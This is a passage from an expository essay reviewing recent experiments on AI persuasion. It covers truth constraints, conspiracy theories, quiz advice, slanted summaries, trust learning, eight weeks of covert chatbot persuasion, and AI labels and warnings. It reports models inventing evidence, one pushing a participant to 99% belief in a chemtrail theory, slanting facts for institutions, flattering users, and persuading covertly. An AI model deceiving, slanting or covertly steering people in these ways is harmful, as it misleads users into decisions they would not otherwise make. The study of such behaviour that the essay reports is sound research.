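A predictor could also rehearse arguments on simulated people, but realistic simulations are hard to build. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had an AI judge rate how human a listener's replies and changes of belief seemed. Real people averaged 80 out of 100, while ordinary language models playing the listener averaged about 65. A naive persuader also convinced these models too easily, so anyone who rehearsed on them would overrate weak arguments.

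A simulation that explicitly tracked related beliefs and updated them after each message scored 81. However, a simulation can seem human without matching a particular person. For example, a simulated pension client could be believable and still accept a transfer that the real client would refuse.

### People who respond alike, or forecasts that are poor

The small gains from tailoring have two possible explanations. People may respond so similarly to good evidence that choosing different arguments for different people adds little. Or their responses may differ a great deal, but in ways today's systems can't predict.

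The size of the gain can't settle this. Suppose the effects of different arguments on one person follow a bell curve, and a persuader uses whichever argument it forecasts will work best. Its gain from forecasting is then the gain that perfect forecasts would bring, multiplied by the correlation between its forecasts and the true effects:

gain from perfect forecasts = observed gain / correlation

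If the 0.43-point gain came from forecasts with a correlation of 0.5, perfect forecasts would add only about 0.9 points. If the correlation was 0.1, they would add 4.3 points, about half the untailored effect of 8.5 points. Searching for the best sequence of facts would be far more useful in the second case.

The best evidence that people respond alike comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. The AI systems in that study had each person's own reasons for an opinion, which should help an AI choose an argument much more than age or gender would, but this information made them only slightly more persuasive.

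The smoking study shows that forecasts of individual reactions are still poor. Including a person's earlier ratings made the forecasts better, but this doesn't establish that different messages work best for different people. The improvement could come simply from some people rating every message higher than others do. Accounting for that would help predict a person's next ratings, but it wouldn't help in choosing which message to send them.

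The same problem affects the evidence that some people are much easier to persuade than others. When Moore, Goodman and colleagues asked people for their opinion after every message, the participants fell into two groups of similar size, one moving by an average of about 4 points and the other by about 44. Most of the change came early. This shows that people differ in how far a given conversation moves them, but not that different arguments would have moved those who barely changed their minds.

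Today's forecasts are too poor to show what an accurate predictor could do, but there is little direct evidence that better ones would make persuasion much stronger on questions of public policy. Prediction should help more where the outcome depends on what a person doesn't know, as in the game and the pension client's decision.

Even a persuader that could predict only which clients are easy to move could skip those who would resist and spend its time on the rest, much as Working America did when it chose which voters to canvass. It could then persuade more people without raising the limit on how far any one of them can be moved.

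## What happens when an AI persuader must stay truthful

Almost all the AI persuaders described so far were free to say false things, and many did. Their results show how far people can be persuaded, but not how much of that persuasion depended on falsehoods. Researchers can find out by imposing a truth constraint, an instruction or rule that the persuader may use only accurate claims.

Two things could limit a persuader who obeys a rule to stay truthful: there may be too few true facts that favour the conclusion, and listeners may be vigilant, which can limit liars as well. Comparing the same persuader with and without the rule mainly measures how much the shortage of favourable facts limits persuasion. Letting persuaders lie and comparing how well they argue for true and false conclusions measures how well vigilance protects people against falsehood.

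### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) made both comparisons. In four studies, 3,996 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about (25 to 75 on a 0–100 scale of belief), and an AI argued for or against it. The conversations typically lasted five or six minutes in the first three studies and nearly ten in the fourth. The studies had no control group, because earlier experiments of this kind had found almost no change in people who talked to an AI about something else.

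The first three studies used GPT-4o. The first used a version whose safeguards researchers had removed, and the second used the ordinary version. In both, the instructions allowed the AI to invent evidence. In the third, researchers told the ordinary version to always use accurate and truthful arguments, and to aim for both accuracy and persuasion. An AI fact-checker with web access then gave each claim supporting the AI's side a score from 0 to 100. The table counts a claim as false if it scored below 40.

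| Version of GPT-4o | Participants | Change in belief when AI argued for the theory | Change when AI argued against it | False claims when arguing for | False claims when arguing against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed, free to lie | 1,092 | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Ordinary, free to lie | 814 | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Ordinary, truth constraint | 818 | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

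Removing the safeguards made little difference, because the ordinary model argued for the theory 97% of the time. One participant in the second study began 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. GPT-4o made up evidence for this, and the participant ended the conversation 99% confident.

When GPT-4o was free to lie, it moved people about as far towards the theories as away from them, even though the fact-checker rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true. On average, then, people's vigilance gave the truth no advantage. Participants rated the AI's arguments as stronger and more informative when it argued for the theory than when it argued against it, and they thought it no more biased.

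Arguing for the truth produced large changes more often. In the first study, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the AI argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. Some people were also easier to persuade than others. Across all four studies, Costello and colleagues estimated how much a person's belief would differ between hearing the case for a theory and hearing the case against it. The difference averaged 17.5 points in the least persuadable quarter of participants and 39.1 in the most persuadable.

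### Why the truth constraint weakened the AI

Requiring the AI to stay truthful cut the effect of arguing for a theory by about 60%, from 11.9 points to 4.6, but hardly changed the effect of arguing against one.

Part of the drop came from the 14.8% of conversations in which the model did not argue for the theory as instructed. When the researchers read 60 of these conversations, they found that the model had often started to set out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by an average of 14.4 points in the conversations where this happened.

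Where the model did argue for the theory, it kept 64% of the standard model's effect, or nearly 8 points. Combining the two groups gives roughly the overall result:

0.852 × 7.8 − 0.148 × 14.4 ≈ 4.5

Of the 7.3 points that the truthfulness constraint removed, about four came from weaker arguments and about three from the model's failure to argue for the theory. Costello and colleagues emphasize the second cause more. The split is rough, because the theories the model didn't argue for may have been those with the least true evidence in their favour.

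An AI company that wants to know whether a truth rule protects its users should look at the 4.6-point figure, since a model that changes sides is part of the protection. The figure of nearly 8 points is more relevant to the dispute about ceilings, because a determined persuader wouldn't change sides.

Even that figure doesn't isolate the effect of true statements, because the constrained model still made false claims. A typical conversation contained about 12 checkable claims, and 5.9% of claims were false, so there were roughly seven false claims in every ten conversations. When the constrained model was told to argue for a theory, the most accurate quarter of its conversations still raised belief by 5.1 points. Persuasion therefore didn't require frequent falsehoods, although these conversations may have been about theories with more true evidence behind them.

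The researchers also recruited participants for each study separately, and those in the third were about 11 years younger on average than those in the second. The comparison between constrained and unconstrained models is therefore less reliable than the comparison within the third study, where the AI was randomly assigned a side to argue.

### Too few good facts, or careful listeners

The drop in persuasiveness seems to come mostly from a shortage of true evidence for false claims. An AI arguing against a false theory has plenty of true facts to use, so having to stay truthful does little to weaken its case. An AI arguing for the theory has to replace invented evidence with whatever true evidence it can find, which is usually weaker.

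The drop also depended on how listeners weighed the evidence. If they had given weak and strong evidence the same weight, the replacement would not have made the AI less persuasive. They apparently paid attention to how well the claims would support the theory if true, even though they were poor at telling whether the claims were true. This fits Mercier's account of people's ability to judge arguments and the earlier finding that people hardly notice when an AI persuader makes more false claims.

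Costello and colleagues distinguish an argument's local truth, whether each claim in it is true, from its global truth, whether its conclusion is true. For example, someone arguing that the government secretly sprays people could truthfully say that aircraft trails sometimes last for hours and that governments have paid for cloud seeding, in which aircraft release chemicals to produce rain. The conclusion would still be false. A truth constraint applies to the individual claims, so it rules out arguing for a false conclusion only if the persuader can't find enough true claims that seem to support it.

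Conspiracy theories are hard to argue for truthfully because nearly all of them are false. Staying truthful should limit a persuader less on political questions, where both sides have true facts to use. That may be why telling a model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*.

A better persuader might also lose less of its persuasive power by having to stay truthful. These studies used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and nothing suggests that it found the most convincing facts available. A predictor might find more convincing ones, and the experiment doesn't show how many GPT-4o missed.

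### Correcting the AI's claims

After the AI had argued for a theory, the researchers told participants that it might have used false information. A second AI, which could read the first conversation and the instructions behind it, then rebutted the false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points in the first study and 15.4 in the second, leaving it 5.8 and 3.2 points lower than before the first conversation. The participant who had become 99% confident about the spraying ended at 10%.

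This result shows that people readily give up a belief when they learn that someone invented the evidence for it. It is much weaker evidence that they would do so after being misled by a selection of true statements. A second AI would then have few false claims to rebut. It would have to supply the missing facts and explain why they change the conclusion, and the listener might reasonably treat this as the other side of an argument. The correction also came within minutes, from researchers who admitted the deception, and a real persuader would be unlikely to offer a prompt correction or an admission.

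### Newer models and public posts

The fourth study tested four leading models of the time. Its instructions again allowed the models to invent evidence, so any restraint came from their training.

| Model | How often it argued for the theory when told to | False claims when told to argue for it | Change in belief when told to argue for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
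| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

Claude, Grok and Gemini raised belief more than GPT-4o had, and also wrote about twice as much. Claude made false claims far less often than Grok or Gemini and was at least as persuasive, which suggests that a persuader gains little by lying more. But three models are too few to establish this, and even Claude's claims were often false.

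When researchers told GPT-5.2 to argue for a conspiracy theory, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and refused outright in another 15.6%. So a company can build a capable model that mostly won't promote conspiracy theories, but these results don't show how persuasive GPT-5.2 could have been if it had argued for them using true facts.

Participants in this study also wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. After the AI argued against the theory, the share of people willing to post in favour of it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share willing to post against it rose by 22.2 points. After Claude, Grok or Gemini argued for the theory, the share willing to post in favour rose by 4 to 9 points, and none of these increases was statistically significant. Yet arguments for and against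 the theory had changed private belief by similar amounts.

Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public because sharing something false can damage their reputation. This fits Mercier's view that people are less vigilant about beliefs they seldom act on. Measures of private belief may therefore exaggerate how far a persuader can change what people do. However, the participants never posted anything, and a voter can act on a private belief without risking embarrassment.

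### Quizzes with right and wrong answers

Conspiracy theories are an unusual subject, and people have little to lose by being wrong about them. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers. In the first of two experiments, 888 people took a quiz of ten two-choice questions. Some worked alone, while others chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or with a person who earned money for persuading them. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Quiz takers knew their partner's advice might not be helpful.

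People who worked alone got 70.2% of the questions right. The table shows how persuaders changed that:

| Persuader | Correct answers when persuader argued for the right one | Correct answers when persuader argued for the wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Paid humans | 78.0% | 62.4% |

When Claude tried to help people, it corrected a net 41% of their wrong answers, and when it tried to mislead them, it spoiled a net 22% of their right ones. The drop in accuracy was still larger than the gain, at 15.1 percentage points against 12.2, because people answering alone were right about 70% of the time and so had more right answers to spoil than wrong ones to correct. The second experiment, with the Chinese model DeepSeek v3, gave a similar result, with 34% corrected and 23% spoiled.

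By this measure, people resisted wrong answers, though far from completely. Because the persuaders could lie, the quizzes measure vigilance against false conclusions, not how much persuasiveness an AI loses by staying truthful. Liu and colleagues also found that some of Claude's advantage over humans was associated with its use of words such as "completely" and "totally". A persuader barred from stating false facts might still sound too certain about true ones.

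*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) helps explain when people resist. In its four experiments, people discussed questions with definite answers, many about physics or probability. An AI could move people who started out 50% confident to a wrong answer about as easily as to a right one. Among people who started out 90% confident, the AI succeeded about 17 percentage points more often when it argued for the right answer.

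Most of that difference came from people who had started with the right answer. Jones and colleagues estimated that an AI could talk 82% of them out of it if they were 50% confident, but only 60% if they were 90% confident. People who started with a wrong answer were nearly as easy to persuade when they were confident as when they were unsure. The plausibility check therefore seems to protect people who know something about the subject. The conspiracy theory experiments recruited only people who were unsure, which may be why they found no average advantage for the truth.

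### Questions that leave no room for selection

The persuaders in these experiments hardly ever misled people with true statements alone. Jones and colleagues found misleading statements without any false ones in only 51 of 3,563 conversations, or 1.4%. When an AI had to argue for a wrong answer, it said something false 94% of the time. These persuaders had no reason to avoid lying, so the results are little evidence of what they could have done under a truth constraint.

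Some questions probably left the AI persuaders little choice but to give up. One asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day was half its day-ten size. The answer is day nine, and persuaders assigned to argue for day five gave up in 54% of conversations. A single line of reasoning settles the question, so no selection of true facts will make day five look correct for long. But persuaders never gave up on 11 of the 30 questions, so some false answers were much easier to defend.

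Misleading statements may still have helped the AI persuade people. It succeeded more often in conversations that contained them, even after Jones and colleagues adjusted for its other strategies. This evidence is weak, because the two researchers who coded the conversations often disagreed about which ones contained misleading statements. Their disagreement also suggests that a ban on paltering would be hard to enforce, since people may disagree about whether a statement misleads even when a fact-checker can establish whether it is false.

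### True stories about vaccines

Outside the laboratory, selection can do harm even if nobody plans it. In a 2024 *Science* paper, Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand estimated how Facebook stories affected Americans' willingness to get a Covid-19 vaccine. MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) describes their method. They showed thousands of people the headlines of 130 stories and measured the effect on their intentions to get vaccinated. They used the results to predict the effect of 13,206 links widely viewed on Facebook in the first three months of 2021, then combined each prediction with the number of people who saw the link.

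CIDRAP's *Study*, a news report on the paper, gives the main estimates. Stories that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation did more harm per view, but they received only 8.7 million of the 2.7 billion views and lowered vaccination intentions by 0.05 percentage points per Facebook user. Unflagged stories that suggested the vaccine was dangerous lowered intentions by 2.28 points, about 46 times as much.

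The most viewed of these stories reported that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after getting a vaccine and that the authorities were investigating. It received 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged stories combined. The article said the cause of death was uncertain, but most people who see a headline on social media never open the article.

A large population produces a steady supply of true but misleading stories. Suppose 50 million adults get a perfectly safe vaccine, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying in any given year. About 1,900 of them will die within two weeks of vaccination by coincidence. A newspaper could report any of these deaths accurately, and a reader who didn't think about the nearly 50 million people who survived would conclude that the vaccine was dangerous.

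Omitting a number can have the same effect. Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024) quotes Allen on the most popular Facebook story before the 2020 American election, about military ballots found in the rubbish, most of them for Donald Trump. The headline didn't mention that there were only nine ballots, seven of them for Trump.

The vaccine study measures reach as well as persuasion. Each view of a false story did more harm than a view of an accurate one, as you would expect if sticking to facts makes a persuader less effective. But accurate stories from well-known newspapers reached far more people, and fact-checkers looking for false statements had no reason to flag them. The overall figures are predictions about intentions, not counts of people who refused a vaccine, so Allen's rough estimate that about three million more Americans might have been vaccinated without these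 stories is much less certain than the number of views.

### Slanting a fixed set of facts

A persuader can slant even a short list of facts. When the models that Giannouris and colleagues tested wrote for an institution with a goal, they rarely left out any of their six facts, but they changed the order and the wording. Seven of the 12 models also gave a significantly larger share of the text to favourable facts.

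Nobody told the models to mislead. In one scenario, a company wanted a supermarket chain to adopt compostable packaging that cost 12% more per unit and had a shorter shelf life in humid warehouses. A model writing a neutral summary listed both drawbacks as considerations. When it wrote for the company, it put them in a section on challenges and "mitigation", next to suggestions for overcoming them, and recommended a trial. This version still included both facts but made them look like problems that somebody had already dealt with.

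The slant was largest in summaries about the media, workplaces and finance, while most models showed almost none on legal matters. Giannouris and colleagues suggest that legal writing encourages a more cautious style. Larger models and models that reason before answering were not consistently fairer.

Every model has the same facts, so this benchmark doesn't test the limit on supply, and it tests the listener's vigilance only slightly. The two annotators who compared pairs of summaries also judged which summary in each pair would make a reasonable person more likely to do what the institution wanted. They chose the goal-driven summary in 80% of the most slanted pairs and 50% of the least slanted. That suggests the slant could influence people's decisions, but the annotators were judging other people's likely reactions, not making decisions themselves.

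Giannouris and colleagues also tested an instruction stricter than a truth constraint. They told two small models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to cover all the facts and not to "soften or amplify" any benefit, cost or risk. The models kept their institutional goals, but the slant in their wording fell by almost two-thirds. The tendency to put favourable facts first halved in Llama and slightly reversed in Qwen.

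Under an instruction like this, the pension adviser would have to tell his client about the lost income, and he couldn't call it a small price for more freedom.

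## Whether people learn which sources to trust

The pension client has to judge her adviser on a single conversation. People may use the same AI assistant every day for years, which gives them many more chances to find out how reliable it is. A listener who can't spot a misleading statement might still notice over time that a source keeps misleading her, and stop relying on it. Mercier is referring to this slower kind of vigilance when he says that a newspaper that prints falsehoods will lose its reputation.

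### Advisers with good and bad records

Jones and colleagues tested whether people learn this about AI. In four experiments, participants answered 30 two-choice questions and said how confident they were. Each then discussed five of the questions with an adviser. The adviser was GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments, and either GPT-5 or another participant in the fourth.

The first four conversations gave the adviser a record. A helpful adviser argued for the right answer every time, a mixed one half the time, and an unhelpful one never. In the fifth conversation the adviser always disagreed with the participant. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation and others didn't. The table shows how often people switched to the AI's answer on the fifth question:

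| Fifth question | Feedback | Helpful AI | Mixed AI | Unhelpful AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One the participant was unsure about | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| One the participant was unsure about | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| One the participant had confidently got right | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| One the participant had confidently got right | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| One the participant was confident about, rightly or wrongly | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |

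With feedback, people relied less on an AI that had misled them. Without it, an AI that had been wrong four times in a row was as persuasive as one that had been right four times. (The difference between 38% and 48% was not statistically significant.)

A confirmed record of accuracy seems to have made people easier to mislead. In the experiment behind the 67% figure, the AI always argued for a wrong answer in the fifth conversation, and participants had started out 95% confident of the right one. People who had seen the AI prove reliable gave up the right answer two-thirds of the time. Feedback cut the unhelpful AI's success from 48% to 21%, but the helpful AI's success was higher with feedback, at 67% compared with 38% without it.

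Jones and colleagues conclude that people's trust in AI starts high and falls when they see it fail. In the fourth experiment, GPT-5 won 83% of disagreements in the first conversation, before it had a track record, while human advisers won 50%. A good record did little to help the human advisers afterwards, perhaps because they often explained their answers badly even when they were right.

Even without feedback, people rejected many false claims. In the second experiment's first four conversations, the helpful AI won 83% of its disagreements and the unhelpful AI won 53%. This advantage for the truth appeared mainly when people were already confident. It also depended on conversation, since people in the third experiment accepted false answers about as often as true ones when the AI stated an answer without giving reasons.

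Yet the people who rejected the unhelpful AI's claims trusted it as much in the fifth conversation as other people trusted the helpful one. They apparently dismissed particular claims without deciding that the source was bad. This is a problem for the idea that vigilance works through reputation, because a source's reputation suffers only if people hold its failures against it.

Participants who learned that the AI had been wrong four times rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, but still followed it 61% of the time on questions they were unsure about. They thought it about as likely that someone had told the AI to mislead them as that it had made honest mistakes. The difference matters because a biased source will tend to err in the same direction, while an honest source's mistakes should vary.

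People who are misled and not corrected may even come to trust the source more. In the conspiracy theory experiments, Costello and colleagues found that people reported greater trust in AI after it argued for a theory than after it argued against one.

The repeated-advice experiments covered only five short conversations in one sitting, and participants earned nothing extra for correct answers. People might learn more from months of using an AI with real money or health at stake, but only if they found out when it had misled them.

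### How a perfect record can hide slant

Jones and colleagues' unhelpful AI argued for wrong answers, so people could use feedback on accuracy to identify it. Such feedback would not help them identify a persuader that makes only true statements.

Suppose the pension client consults an AI assistant that may be one of three kinds. She thinks there is a 50% chance that it is accurate and fair, a 20% chance that it is accurate but slanted, and a 30% chance that it is careless, which would make only 80% of its claims true. She looks up 20 of its claims and finds that all of them are true. A careless assistant would manage this only about 1.2% of the time, so she can nearly rule that out:

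| Kind of assistant | Before checking | After 20 true claims |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and fair | 50% | 71% |
| Accurate but slanted | 20% | 28% |
| Careless | 30% | 0.5% |

She now has excellent reason to believe the assistant's next claim. But the checks haven't helped her tell whether it is fair or slanted, because either kind of assistant would have passed all 20. She should still think it two and a half times as likely to be fair as slanted. Her estimate of the chance that it is slanted has risen from 20% to 28%.

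Most people probably don't keep their trust in an assistant's facts separate from their trust in its advice, as a perfect reasoner would. Someone who takes accuracy as a sign of general reliability will rely more on a slanted assistant the more of its statements she checks and finds true. A truth constraint could make this worse. It would stop the assistant from lying to steer her, but it would also prevent the errors that might have led her to trust it less.

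A persuader could also be fair about everything except the one decision it cares about. The third experiment comes close to testing this, since the helpful AI gave good advice four times and then argued for a wrong answer. Its record helped it persuade people in the last conversation, even though it lied there. A persuader that said only true things could use the same approach and still have a perfect record for truthfulness afterwards.

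### Feedback that would expose slant

To find out whether an assistant is slanted, the client needs evidence that a slanted assistant would produce more often than a fair one. A pattern in the assistant's omissions could be such evidence. Every short answer leaves something out, but a fair assistant's omissions should not all favour the same side.

Suppose that after each of several decisions she learns the most important fact the assistant left out. That fact counts against the assistant's advice 50% of the time if the assistant is fair and 90% of the time if it is slanted. Each omission that counts against the advice multiplies the odds that the assistant is slanted by 0.9 / 0.5, or 1.8. Five in a row multiply them by about 19, which would raise her estimate from 28% to 88%. So she could learn about slant quickly if someone told her what was missing.

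People will seldom learn which sources to trust from the results of their decisions, partly because those results often come too late. Jones and colleagues also point out that when a job application fails, it may be impossible to know whether the advice the applicant followed was to blame, and that many historical, personal and political questions never get a definite answer.

A second source can reveal omissions much sooner, as CNN did for the Fox News viewers. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), a research agenda, suggests that showing people different chatbot personas might help them judge for themselves, but notes that researchers have hardly studied whether this would reduce bias or manipulation. Several personas from one company might all leave out the same facts.

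People sometimes resist a slant that conflicts with their values. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), 336 people discussed defence spending with chatbots that presented accurate facts in terms of particular values. A third of the conservatives resisted the chatbot that favoured a cut, and over half of the liberals resisted the one that favoured an increase. These participants became more firmly attached to their original positions. Relying on a conflict with one's values is a poor way to detect slant, because it would lead people to reject a fair case they disliked and accept a slanted one they agreed with.

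An auditor has better methods for detecting slant than any single user. Giannouris and colleagues could measure it because they had the same model summarise the same facts with and without a goal. An auditor could also pose as thousands of different people and ask an assistant the same question, to check whether it leaves out the loss of guaranteed income only for those likely to transfer their pensions. A single client can't make this comparison because she sees only her own answers.

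### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested whether a chatbot can steer people a long way by nudging them over time, as it might if people are slow to notice slant. The study divided 3,160 people into three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two used an ordinary chatbot, and one of these groups then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

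Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects are equivalent to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points.

The covert arguments moved people only about a tenth as far as an open attempt at persuasion did. It's hard to explain this by saying that people sensed the covert arguments and resisted them, because an open attempt gives people more reason to resist. That explanation could still hold if people particularly dislike political arguments they didn't ask for.

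Dilution is a simpler explanation, because most of what people ask a chatbot has nothing to do with economic policy. If the average person read about a tenth as much argument over the eight weeks as an open conversation contains, and each argument had its usual effect, the average shift would be close to the one Velez and colleagues found. The same would be true if one person in ten discussed the policy at length and nobody else mentioned it. The earliest arguments also had weeks to fade, while the open conversation came at the end.

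People may also have paid little attention. Someone who wants help with a tax form may skim past a remark about tax policy. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models moved people towards a political side when told to argue for it, but had no detectable effect when they simply provided information. Campaigns also have trouble getting replies. Tadepalli mentions one in the 2026 American midterm elections whose chatbot texted voters and got responses from only 1.7% of them.

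Dilution and inattention together probably explain most of the result. Comparing people who often raised the policy with people who rarely did would help test this. If the chatbot changed the first group's views much more, that would suggest dilution rather than resistance, although people who like discussing a policy may differ from others in how easily they change their minds. The small shift doesn't show that people learned to distrust the chatbot, since they may have seen too few of its arguments to learn anything from them.

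Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger of AI persuasion to democracy, because chatbots can't force people into openly persuasive conversations. This is good evidence that a chatbot would struggle to shift opinion quietly on a subject its users seldom raise. It is less reassuring about the pension client, who raises the subject herself, reads the answer closely, and may make an irreversible decision the same week.

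### Labels and warnings

If people can't detect a persuader's slant themselves, somebody could warn them about it. The simplest warning is that they are dealing with an AI, and since August 2026 the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know this. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* tested such labels on 1,500 British adults who talked to a chatbot arguing for a policy. The chatbot moved people by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 with a prominent one. The label added no new information, since at least 98% of every group knew they had been talking to a chatbot.

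Labels don't seem to help with written messages either, where people are less likely to know who the author is. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing them*, describes an experiment with over 1,500 Americans. Messages about public policies were equally persuasive whether they were labeled as written by an AI or by a human expert, even though most participants believed the labels.

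Telling people what the AI is trying to do works much better. A third group in the British experiment saw the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and an order to hide its aim. The chatbot's effect fell to 6.3 points. Like the land sellers who opened the envelope, these participants judged the persuader harshly once they knew what it was doing. They argued back more, found the campaign's methods less acceptable, and favoured stronger penalties for it.

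A more general warning may also help. Orchinik and Rand (2026) report two experiments with 3,208 Americans in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. The warning was that people can prompt AI systems to persuade, and that these systems may present information selectively and emphasise one side. It reduced the persuasive effect of GPT-4.1, which discussed housing policy, by 1.8 points in the first experiment. In the second, it reduced the effect of Grok 4.5, which discussed various political questions, by 3.2 points, a result just short of statistical significance. Also telling participants which side the AI would argue for made no significant difference.

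Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings reduced persuasion by 48% overall, a figure that averages the percentage reductions. In points, the average reduction was 2.1, while people who saw no warning moved by an average of 8.4, which suggests a reduction closer to a quarter. The 8.4 is very uncertain, so the true proportion could be higher or lower. The evidence that warnings reduce persuasion is strong, but the evidence that they halve it is weaker.

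The warning did not significantly reduce people's general trust in AI, which fell by less than a point on a 100-point scale. But in both experiments the AI was trying to persuade people, so the results don't show whether a warning would also make people discount fair advice.

An earlier experiment suggests that it might. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about a mistaken belief they held on economic policy. Telling them that ChatGPT was biased against their party made it 28% less persuasive. Because ChatGPT was correcting a mistake, the warning helped people keep their false beliefs.

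Warnings may also work less well against factual claims than against political arguments. That may be why Costello and colleagues found no clear effect from a similar disclosure in their conspiracy theory experiment. People might also get used to warnings they see every day. And companies that write their own disclosures can leave out important facts. A pension firm could truthfully describe its assistant as helping people "explore their options" without mentioning that the firm earns fees when they transfer their pensions.

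### Fluent, helpful and apparently disinterested

Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, proposes a reason why people might not be on their guard with AI in the first place. Speaking fluently about a complicated subject is hard, so a person who does it has usually thought about the subject. Giving patient, detailed help takes time and effort, so a person who does it usually cares. A language model does both with almost no effort. Maynard calls such features "honest non-signals" because the AI really is fluent and helpful, but these qualities aren't evidence of thought or care as they would be in a person.

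People have learned to discount low-effort messages from advertisers and politicians, who obviously want something. Maynard argues that AI is different because its answers seem to have taken effort and it has no visible stake in what the user believes, even if the company behind it does. He adds that people may ask an AI whether an argument is good or a source is trustworthy, and so rely on it to do the checking. Training can also teach models to agree with users, without the usual signs of flattery.

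Maynard's hypothesis is about AI that companies design to be useful, not AI that someone has set up to manipulate people. Maynard acknowledges that nobody has tested it directly, but several of the experiments are relevant to parts of it.

The claim about motives has the most support. In the British experiment, knowing that they were talking to an AI didn't protect people, but learning the AI's aim halved its effect. This suggests that people could discount a biased source but had seen no reason to. Maynard also predicts that warnings and clear feedback about errors will restore vigilance, and both did to some extent.

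The claim about fluency has less support. AI persuaders lost their lead when Hackenburg and colleagues limited them to the debaters' speed and message length, even though the AIs were presumably still fluent and polite. But the debaters were fluent too, so the comparison can't show how much fluency helped both sides.

People may also be less guarded with AI for a reason that Maynard doesn't consider. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or evening. An AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. They saw little point in trying to convince something they believed couldn't change its mind. Stanford Graduate School of Business's *AI Writes Persuasive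 Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* likewise reports that people are more open to an opposing view when they think it comes from an AI.

But according to *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Boissin and colleagues found in 2025 that conversations were about equally persuasive whether people thought their partner was an AI or a human. The study concerned conspiracy theories, where people may care more about the evidence than about winning the argument.

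Flattery may help AI persuaders too. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, people were more likely to switch to the AI's answer if its first message flattered them. The researchers didn't assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the difference. GPT-5 was also very persuasive, even though it flattered people much less than GPT-4.5 did.

Maynard speculates that sophisticated users might be especially vulnerable, because they use AI more, trust themselves to notice problems, and are good at finding reasons for what they already believe. Jones and colleagues found some evidence against this, since people who enjoy thinking hard were somewhat better at resisting the AI. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about the subject were no better than anyone else. But while careful thought could expose a wrong answer to a physics question, it can't give the pension client a fact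 she has never heard.
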